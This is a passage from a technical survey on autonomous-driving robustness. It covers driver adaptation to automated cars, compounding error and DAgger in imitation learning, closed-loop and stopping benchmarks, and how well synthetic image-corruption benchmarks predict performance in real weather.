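The data also do not show that drivers were taking advantage of the Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo leaves more room ahead, which alone may allow drivers to merge closer to it. They recommend that automated cars add a buffer of at least 2 metres. But if the extra room is part of the reason for the short gaps, a larger buffer could encourage more cut-ins.

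In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) describe a field test in the Netherlands of how a car's appearance alone affects other drivers. The same professional driver drove the same car in the same way on every run, but on some runs the car had a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker. As it approached, 18 drivers waiting in a parking area signalled the last moment at which they would pull out in front of it.

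The drivers accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car looked automated. They also left less room when moving back in front of it after overtaking, but did not follow it more closely. Telling some of them that the car was very safe reduced their average gap from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Since the car's driving did not change, the difference must come from what people believed about it. However, all 18 participants were men, most worked in technical fields, and they signalled their decisions at the junction without pulling out.

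Other studies suggest that people don't all adapt in the same way. In a Chinese field test that Soni and colleagues review, drivers who trusted automated cars followed them more closely, while sceptics kept further back. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports significant changes in over 90% of participants in a driving simulator, but the changes differed between participants. In a pilot study by the British transport research company TRL, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated car, but most judged the gap much as they would with any other car.

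The findings for pedestrians are also mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of automated cars, and an online survey in which 493 people said they were more willing to cross in front of them. People may not act as they say they would, and neither study put anyone at physical risk. The University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles* describes another experiment, in which higher trust was linked to more jaywalking and fewer glances at oncoming cars.

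Some researchers have run these studies on real streets. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed how 67 people reacted to the seemingly driverless car. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how the trust and behaviour of 33 pedestrians changed with experience at junctions where a commercial robotaxi service was already running.

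Stronger claims about exploitation are still forecasts. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, predicts that pedestrians, cyclists and delivery drivers will learn that robotaxis always yield and take advantage of this until city traffic is gridlocked. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this: if a car always gives way, everyone else does best by going first. But none of these studies measured such a change across a city over several years.

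The measured effects are smaller, but they still matter for training. Waymo's recordings include people's reactions to its cars at the time, so newer recordings can capture some of the adaptation. However, each software update can change how the cars drive, and people may then adapt again. So a company has to keep checking its predictions against recent behaviour, even in a city where its cars have driven for years.

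## How a machine's own errors take it into unfamiliar situations

A car travelling at 50 km/h and pointing 2° away from its lane drifts sideways by about half a metre every second. Human drivers correct this almost at once, so recordings of their driving contain few moments when the car is well off course and heading for the kerb. If a policy trained on those recordings makes a 2° error, the camera soon shows a view that isn't in them. The next steering command is then less reliable, and the car may drift further. The policy's own error has caused this distribution shift, since the weather, the road and the other drivers are the same as in training.

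Researchers call this compounding error. It can affect any policy that learns by imitation. A robot arm that nudges a cup while reaching for it ends up in an unfamiliar situation if nobody nudged the cup in the demonstrations.

### How fast errors can grow

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when a policy imitates an expert imperfectly, the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step is assigned a cost from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

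*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out the proof line by line. In simplified form, it starts from the probabilities of a mistake at each step, which add up to εT. The chance that the policy has made at least one mistake by any given step is therefore at most εT. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do and adds no cost. After a mistake, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every step costs 1. The extra cost of any one step is then at most εT, and over T steps

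J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²,

where J is the total expected cost, π the policy and π* the expert.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most εT = 0.1.

Some tasks do reach the bound. Suppose the policy errs only on the first step, and that a mistake there ruins all 100 steps. An average error rate of 0.001 over the 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake at the start, so the expected number of ruined steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly but are just as irreversible, the expected number is about 5.

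Most driving errors can be corrected, so εT² is a worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound that grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. If a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 3, the bound in the example is 0.3. On a wide, straight road u is small, but for a robot that has knocked a glass off the table it may be as large as the number of steps left in the task. In this bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and ordinary training on demonstrations does nothing to keep that rate low.

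The εT² bound also treats each action as either right or wrong. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so by that standard a good driving policy would be wrong nearly all the time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, 1 cm would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

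### Collecting corrections where the policy goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell address this problem with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A policy first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then controls the machine while the expert specifies the right action for every situation that arises. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can take control part of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

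Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary imitation, extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger and one lap of corrections per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the imitating policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the demonstrations never showed how to clear an obstacle from right beside it.

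The game put a fallen kart back on the track, but real cars and robots can break. Each round of DAgger on a physical machine gives control to a policy that still makes mistakes, so someone must be ready to intervene. The expert must also label what the policy should have done, and may find it hard to judge the right steering angle for a car they are not steering. The theory assumes a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shift & Drift* that the method also suits existing driving datasets poorly, because the drivers are no longer available to provide corrections.

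An expert's corrections can't help a machine that has no way to recover from its errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, on the hardest tasks, questioning the expert during training does not improve the guarantee on the machine's performance.

### Ordinary turns

Open-loop tests use recorded data, so they can estimate a policy's error rate in the situations the expert encountered, but they can't show what its mistakes would have led to. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan driving benchmark, reports that learned planners did best in open-loop tests and a simple rule-based planner did best in closed-loop tests. The simulated traffic followed rules similar to the rule-based planner's, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage.

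*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger gap when it tested six released end-to-end driving models on a basic manoeuvre, the right-angle turn. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark in which a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded moment, the four models with a score planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully. All six then drove 269 turns in three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which reconstruct scenes from real recordings. The table gives the percentage of turns passed, under a more lenient rule than on NAVSIM.

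| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| The team's own policy | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The six released models averaged 36%. Other traffic was seldom the problem, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten failed turns. NAVSIM did not detect these failures partly because about half of its turn samples begin with the car already turning, so a plan that continues the same movement usually succeeds.

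Gao and colleagues measured how the garage model's own driving affects its plans. When the model planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2 to 3% of frames. This rose to 12% when it planned from positions it had reached itself.

Small heading errors were enough to make the car fail turns. Turning the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when it was turned to one side, which differed between models. The team also tried rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. With this correction, the car completed 36 of 71 turns it had previously failed, compared with three when the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction.

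In failed turns, the first bad plan typically came when the car was within about half a metre of the human path, closer than it usually was in successful turns. This doesn't quite fit the usual account, in which a car fails after straying far from its training data. Most of the models also corrected their drift on straight roads, but they had trouble correcting a small heading error in the middle of a turn. The study doesn't establish what in the models causes this.

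The team started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded human driving raised this to 51%, and closed-loop training with DAgger then raised it to 76%. Software that knew the map supplied the corrections, and collecting the data took about 28 hours of GPU time, with no risk to a real car. The policy also improved in the other two simulators, where it had not trained. When the team left out the corrections from situations the policy had reached itself, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points.

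Pushing the car off course and teaching it to return was less useful. A policy trained this way recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for one trained for just as long without them, but it did no better on turns without a push. This may be because artificial errors differ from the ones a policy makes itself.

A model can be weak at turning without its overall score showing it. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM's own measure, although one passed 68% of the turns and the other 51%. That measure mostly reflects how a car reacts to scripted traffic, some of which is programmed to steer into it. The HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places, so most differences between models on those turns are too uncertain to support a ranking.

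### Noisy controls and new cities

In *Shift & Drift*, published in July 2026, Canevaro and colleagues forced cars off course by adding noise to their acceleration and steering commands. Some of the noise was independent from moment to moment, like a mechanical jitter. The rest was correlated over about half a second, so it kept pushing the car the same way, as a crosswind might. They also tested the cars' planners, without noise, on 1,182 scenes that drones had filmed in four German cities and San Francisco, many of which had far more pedestrians and cyclists than the training data.

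The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score out of 100, with other road users repeating their recorded movements. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, though PLUTO adds a layer of rules. CaRL learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning).

| Planner | Familiar cities | Strong jitter | Strong correlated noise | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
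| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 |

Without noise, four of the five planners performed about equally well. Correlated noise did more damage than jitter because its errors added up instead of cancelling out, even though by the paper's formulas it was only about half as large at any given moment. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially disturbed positions, but this evidently wasn't enough to protect them.

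The most natural explanation for CaRL's lead is that it was trained in situations that its own actions created. But its training also rewarded progress, safety and comfort, which are largely what the score measures. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

CaRL's lead in the new cities is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenes there. They differed most in progress along the route, where CaRL covered 83% of the human driver's distance and PDM-Closed 50%. The team had also loosened several limits for these scenes, such as letting cars stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. Under the original limits, even the recorded human drivers scored only about 65.

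### When the right action is to stop

A car in an unfamiliar situation can often avoid making things worse by stopping. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether learned models do this. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same road and traffic but one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or roadworks without their warning sign. The changes fall into 17 classes, none of which were in the models' training data.

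The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their rates on the standard routes. PlanT 2.0, the strongest model on those routes, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. A rule-based planner that the team had extended to handle the new scenes fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which shows that nearly all of those scenes were solvable.

The worst results came from scenes that called for stopping, waiting or following slowly. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the scores of the four best models fell from around 100 to zero. TransFuser++, which has lidar as well as a camera, detected a vehicle blocking the road in one scene and still planned to drive on at full speed. SimLingo, a vision-language model, hit people walking along the road in 87% of cases. Better vision alone would not fix this, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions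 of objects from the simulator and still had the largest drop of the four on fully blocked roads. When the team removed the cones from roadworks and left only the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. A monitor that triggers braking might catch some of these cases, as a later section discusses.

CARLA's usual driving score can hide such failures. It multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other offences, so a car that correctly stops at a closed road loses points for not finishing. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby tested how much this matters in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (November 2026) by narrowing the gap between two parked cars in 12 stages, from 3.64 metres to nothing. They counted the four narrowest gaps, all below 2.30 metres, as blocked for a car 1.84 metres wide.

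At each gap width, an agent's commitment is the estimated probability that it tries to pass, and its competence is the estimated probability that it passes without touching anything. The width at which each probability crosses 50% is a failure boundary. TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, had boundaries of 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it mostly attempted only gaps it could get through. SimLingo attempted every gap, including the closed one, but its competence boundary was about 3.38 metres.

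The team also defined a summary measure called decision accuracy:

½ × [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)]

An agent that always stops scores 0.5. The table compares driving scores at the blocked widths with decision accuracy, which also covers two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic.

| Agent | Driving score, blocked widths | Stops in 12 runs | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
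| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 44.0 | 3 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser++ | 40.6 | 12 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 0.44 |
| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Rule-based expert | 37.8 | 12 | 0.74 |
| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 0.26 |

SimLingo earned the highest driving score by forcing its way past the parked cars in every run. This doesn't always lead to a high score, since BridgeDrive did the same and came last. Stopping in one setting also doesn't guarantee stopping in another. TransFuser++ stopped at every blocked gap here, but it didn't stop reliably at the trucks and hay bales in *Fail2Drive*, and it never waited for a gap in oncoming traffic when it should have.

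Bulat and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated warehouse robot and found that further training can remove the ability to stop. They tested the robot on stacks of cartons that the further training did not include. The original policy stopped at blocked gaps in all 15 trials but passed cleanly through passable ones in only 11 of 35. After the whole model had trained on demonstrations from two other layouts, it passed cleanly through passable gaps in all 35 trials. A developer who counted only successful passages would have recorded a large improvement, but the retrained model also drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked trials.

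### How much the simulator matters

CARLA's images look like a computer game, so failures there may reveal little about real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly, but their paired routes share the same artificial look, so a drop in performance between them must come from the change in the scene. They also argue that testing such dangerous events on real roads is often infeasible, and that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world.

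The argument from pairs is convincing, especially because PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images and still failed. The claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary is weaker, since a model trained on real roads could do badly in CARLA because of the simulator's graphics and still drive well outside it. CARLA also has few objects and scripted events, which may encourage shortcuts that more varied real data would discourage. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their study partly for this reason.

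The reconstructed scenes look much more realistic, and one check tested whether flaws in the images could explain the failed turns. From the human driver's recorded positions, garage planned almost as reliably on reconstructed images as on real ones, with 5 bad plans out of 182 compared with 4. But the check covers only one model, at positions where the original cameras had been and a reconstruction should be at its best. Image flaws cannot affect the results in *Shift & Drift*, because its planners receive the positions of objects instead of images. However, its noise is a standard stress test and does not reproduce the faults of any particular car.

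Simulated physics and control also affect the results. When Gao and colleagues replaced the software that turns plans into steering in Odyssey, their policy passed only 6 of 12 turns it had passed before. In CARLA, Bulat and colleagues ran one test twice with identical settings and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, because the physics diverged after a collision. They say they don't yet know whether real vehicles and robots would have the same failure boundaries. The exact pass rates are therefore weak evidence about performance on real roads, where commercial robotaxis make ordinary turns every day. Comparisons of one model with itself, before and after a small change, are more likely to hold there.

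## Corruption benchmarks and how well they predict real conditions

Real photographs of bad weather, such as those in ACDC, are slow to collect and expensive to label. A corruption benchmark avoids most of this time and expense by adding artificial damage to clean images that already have labels. Researchers can then test every model on the same streets with the same snow at the same strength, so a drop in a model's score can only come from the damage.

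### From a clean image to a score

Most of these benchmarks follow the method of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruption functions to ImageNet's validation photographs, which the models had not seen in training. The functions cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so one photograph produces 75 damaged copies. The functions create covariate shift artificially, since they change the image but not the object it shows, and every copy keeps the original's label.

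The models train only on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich then measure the error rate E of a model f on each corruption c at each severity s, and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE_c(f) = Σₛ E_{s,c}(f) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's error on each corruption divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, averaged over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mCE is usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

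Suppose two models have these error rates in percent, with fog as the corruption:

| Model | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Fog total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New model | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 280 |

The new model's corruption error for fog is 280/350, or 80%. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's clean error at every severity, which leaves only the errors that the fog added:

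(280 − 5 × 20) / (350 − 5 × 40) = 180/150 = 120%

The new model is therefore better than AlexNet by the first measure, because it makes fewer mistakes at every level of fog, but worse by the second, because fog increases its error rate more.

The same reversal occurred with real models. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had a lower mCE than AlexNet (76.7 against 100) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0 against 100). Clean accuracy can also rank models differently from both measures. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

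Absolute error is what matters to a passenger, because a model that guesses at random does no worse on degraded images and so has a relative error close to zero. Relative error is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design handles degraded images better or is simply more accurate in general.

### From photographs to driving

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection. It measured the share of its score on uncorrupted images that a detector keeps, averaged over all corruptions and severities. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, kept 60% on the simple photographs of the Pascal VOC dataset and 50% on the more varied COCO. On Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects, it kept 33%, with average precision falling from 36.4 to 12.2.

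These detectors are now obsolete, but two findings have held up well. A stronger image encoder made detectors more robust, whereas a better design for the part that draws the boxes raised clean scores but left the share of the clean score kept under corruption at about 50%. That fits the later success of frozen encoders in driving policies. The size of the change to the pixels also did not reliably predict the harm. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels but did far more damage than fog and brightness, which alter nearly every pixel but leave local shapes intact.

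Other researchers carried the method to further parts of a car's perception. In 2023, Kong, Xie and colleagues, in *RoboDepth*, tested 42 models that estimate the distance of every pixel from a single camera image. Their 18 corruptions fall into three groups: weather and lighting, sensor faults and movement, and data processing. The error measure combines AbsRel, the average error as a fraction of the true distance, with δ₁, the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth:

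error = (AbsRel − δ₁ + 1) / 2

As in ImageNet-C, the team divided each model's errors by those of a baseline, here MonoDepth2, so the baseline scores 100 and a perfect model scores 0. The best outdoor model, the transformer-based MonoViT, had a mean corruption error of 75, a quarter less than the baseline. DIFFNet scored 95 overall, but 79 on weather and lighting and 125 on sensor faults and movement, so a developer worried about a vibrating camera would do better with the baseline.

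Robo3D, a 2023 benchmark from some of the same researchers, did the same for lidar. Because lidar records points instead of pixels, its corruptions include false returns from snow, missing laser beams and interference from other lidars.

Many recent driving systems combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the surroundings as seen from above. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboBEV, a benchmark that tests 33 models of this kind. Its test set, nuScenes-C, contains 866,736 corrupted images from a car with six cameras. Robo3D uses the same name for one of its lidar test sets, so scores on "nuScenes-C" are not always comparable. Six of RoboBEV's eight corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and loss of colour detail. The other two are specific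 to systems with several cameras. "Camera crash" removes two, four or five of the six cameras, and "frame lost" drops individual images at random.

Models that scored higher on clean images generally scored higher on corrupted ones too, but they didn't always keep a larger share of their clean score. Models that used a long history of earlier frames were much more robust, as were those that had been pretrained on other data and did not depend on an explicit depth estimate.

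Xie and colleagues chose severities that would not reduce performance to nothing, because a test that every model fails can't distinguish between them. To simulate a broken lidar, for example, they kept only the points within 45° of straight ahead, since the models did very badly with no points at all (Zhang and colleagues found scores of zero). This is sensible for comparing models, but "hard" snow was set at a level the designers found useful, which may be milder or more severe than a winter storm.

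### Scores in 2026

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares four bird's-eye-view models with and without a repair module. The table gives the IoU between predicted and true vehicle areas, out of 100, averaged over three severities. In this test, a camera crash removes one, two or four of the six cameras.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Snow | Dark | Camera crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
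| LSS with repair | 33.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.3 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| SimpleBEV with repair | 55.9 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 13.4 |
| GaussianLSS with repair | 43.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 31.6 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 25.3 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 27.5 |
| BEVFormer with repair | 47.0 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 39.7 |

Without the repair module, the models lost between 40% and 75% of their clean scores. SimpleBEV had the best clean score by a wide margin but did much worse than BEVFormer under every corruption.

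The module first predicts the current bird's-eye view from the previous one and the car's own movement, without using the new images. It then compares this prediction with the damaged view and adds only the parts of that view that appear reliable. Earlier methods mix past and present views directly, which also mixes in the damage. When Zhuo and colleagues tried two such methods on SimpleBEV, the average score under corruption rose from 15.5 to between 20 and 22. The module's prediction alone scored 30.1, and adding information from the damaged view raised the score to 32.8.

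Most of the repair therefore comes from memory. That would also explain why the repaired scores hardly vary with the type of damage. It raises a doubt about safety, because a prediction from past frames can't include a car that has just pulled out of a side street. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the second step to find such cars, but most vehicles in a frame were already visible in the one before, so an average over all vehicles would barely change if that step failed on the new ones. BEVFormer with the module is also slow, processing 2.4 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 6 metres between frames.

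One result suggests that a high score may not reflect good use of the cameras. With the module, BEVFusion, which combines cameras with an undamaged lidar, scored 71.7 out of 100 on detection with clean images and 72.0 with foggy ones. Fog should not make detection easier, and the difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also fit a system that relies almost entirely on its lidar and its memory.

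Most suites consist of still images, but *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) uses video. It contains ten clean clips and 600 damaged ones, made by applying 12 corruptions at five severities to each clean clip. The clean clips come from two days of driving in Michigan, last about four seconds each, and show no rain or snow. They have no labelled objects, so they can't give a detection score by themselves. The dataset's main use is to test software that estimates camera health. Each clip has a health index between 0 and 1, and a baseline model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true values. The estimates tracked underexposure and motion blur well, but barely responded to defocus or JPEG damage. The index is calculated from the severity setting, so it falls as severity rises whether or not a detector would perform worse.

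### Training on damaged images

Augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training data. It can fix the part of the problem caused by unfamiliar appearance, as training on foggy images did for Panwar and colleagues' detector.

Altered training images can help even when they don't look like weather. Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which changes textures but mostly preserves shapes, and trained a detector on both the originals and the repainted copies. Its score on damaged Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its clean score stayed at about 36. They also tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, where the artificial fog thickens with distance as real fog does. In the densest fog, with a visibility of about 150 metres, the detector kept 72% of its clean score, up from 51% without the repainted images, although it had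 never trained on fog.

Training on the benchmark's own corruptions would make the test much weaker. Artificial snow, for example, comes from a short program that produces flakes with a typical size, brightness and spacing. A model trained on thousands of such images can learn to ignore exactly those flakes. Its score then measures how well it handles that program's output, and is little evidence of how it would handle real snow or any other corruption absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this practice and supply four extra corruptions for use during development. They also cite experiments in which networks trained on one kind of corruption did no better on others.

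Whether training on one corruption helps with another depends on how similar the two are. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured this for 40 corruptions. They count two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one makes a model more robust to the other. The corruptions fell into six overlapping groups, including blurs, changes of lighting and colour distortions. They then tested 21 existing models on all 40. The accuracy losses had an average correlation of 0.67 within groups and only 0.10 between them, so a model that lost little accuracy on one corruption usually lost little on the others in the same group.

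A test on corruptions held back from training can still be easy if they resemble the ones used in training. Zhuo and colleagues trained their repair module on fog, brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks, then tested it on snow, darkness, dead cameras, noise and a third attack. The module did about as well on the second set as on the first. But the brightness and darkness corruptions both multiply every pixel by a constant, and lost frames and dead cameras both remove the true view from some cameras. Snow and noise are a fairer test of how the module handles unfamiliar corruptions.

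### Comparisons with real weather

Michaelis and colleagues were among the first to compare artificial image damage with the effects of real conditions. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested it on that dataset's rain, snow and night images. Adding repainted images to the training data improved performance in all three conditions, as it had with artificial damage. They concluded that progress on the benchmark corresponds to progress in real conditions.

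Their figures also contain a counterexample. On damaged COCO images, the detector trained only on repainted images kept the largest share of its clean score, at 66%, compared with 59% for mixed training and 50% for ordinary training. On real night images, the detector with mixed training kept the most, at 75%, compared with 72% for ordinary training and 70% for repainted images alone.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (May 2025). They scored about two dozen segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, both on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC's real images of fog, night, rain and snow. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models.

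The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the artificial test puts two randomly chosen models in the same order as the real one, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. Guessing would give 50%.

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
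| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

In the study, models' performance in real fog correlated more strongly with their performance on artificial frost (0.680) than on artificial fog (0.349). A developer who wants to know which model will do best in real fog would therefore learn more from the frost test.

The way these corruptions are made may explain the difference. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern that, unlike real fog, does not thicken with distance, so it may veil a nearby car as heavily as one 100 metres away. The frost corruption blends in a photograph of ice crystals, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that models may respond to this much as they do to fog. The difference could also be due to chance. For 26 independent models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.349 runs from about 0 to 0.65, and the one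 around 0.680 runs from about 0.40 to 0.85.

The weak result for night is simpler to explain, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The study therefore compared overexposed daytime images with real darkness. A low correlation is to be expected, and it gives little evidence about whether properly simulated darkness predicts performance at night. RoboBEV and *DRIVE-C* both include a separate darkness corruption, which would allow a better comparison.

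The high average correlation of 0.759 may partly reflect general progress in model design, since the models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023) and newer models tend to do better on nearly any test. Developers usually have to choose between models of similar quality, and the benchmark would rank fewer of those pairs correctly. The correlation alone also can't establish how much better the corrupted score predicts real performance than the ordinary clean score does.

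Laugros and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing accuracy losses instead of accuracy. Across their 21 models, losses on ImageNet-C had an average correlation of 0.702 with losses on five sets of unusual real images. A mix of 18 corruptions, three from each of the study's six groups, raised this to 0.748. The correlation varied with the type of shift. For ImageNet-C, it was 0.857 on a new set of ordinary photographs and 0.565 on paintings and other artistic versions of objects. None of the five sets consists of bad weather, so the study supports using a varied mix of corruptions in general but doesn't show that such a mix predicts performance on a snowy road.

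### Two readings of the evidence

Researchers draw quite different conclusions from results like these. Agnihotri and colleagues write that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images", though they warn that the match is poor for fog and night. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the same research group in Mannheim, lists as a contribution the finding that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real-world shifts. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, and reports that their robustness has improved more slowly than their scores on clean images.

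The evidence for that finding comes only from segmentation, where the benchmark includes both artificial corruptions and ACDC. The detection benchmark uses only artificial corruptions, so it shows which detectors cope best with those but doesn't test whether the same detectors cope best with real weather.

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 23 corruptions, adjusting the rain and snow to match the contrast and colour of real weather photographs. They warn that the ranking of the models may still not hold for real images. Artificial corruptions may favour some models over others, and they did not test combinations such as low light with motion blur.

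Hasan and Peng also show that labels sometimes have to change with the image. Seven of the 23 corruptions crop the picture, shift the viewpoint or cover part of the crowd, so some people are no longer visible. Keeping the original count would penalise a model for not counting them. Hasan and Peng therefore corrected the labels, which removed a median of 9.4% of the heads for these seven corruptions. The same problem can arise in a driving benchmark when heavy fog completely hides a distant car, because the label still lists a car that no detector could find.

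The warning in *CrowdCC* and the claim in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* conflict less than they appear to, because only the Mannheim group compared its results with real images. It found reasonable agreement for one task on one dataset. Hasan and Peng had no such comparison and made no claim. So far, the evidence supports only a rough ranking of segmentation models, and the support is strongest for snow. For detection, depth and bird's-eye views, a developer would have to repeat the comparison with real images. Kong and colleagues used ACDC and other real driving images to check how faithful their simulated corruptions were, but realistic images don't guarantee that models will rank as they would in real conditions. In the ACDC comparison, artificial snow looked quite unlike real snow, yet it predicted results in the real condition better than the other corruptions did in theirs.

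### From a ranking to a failure rate

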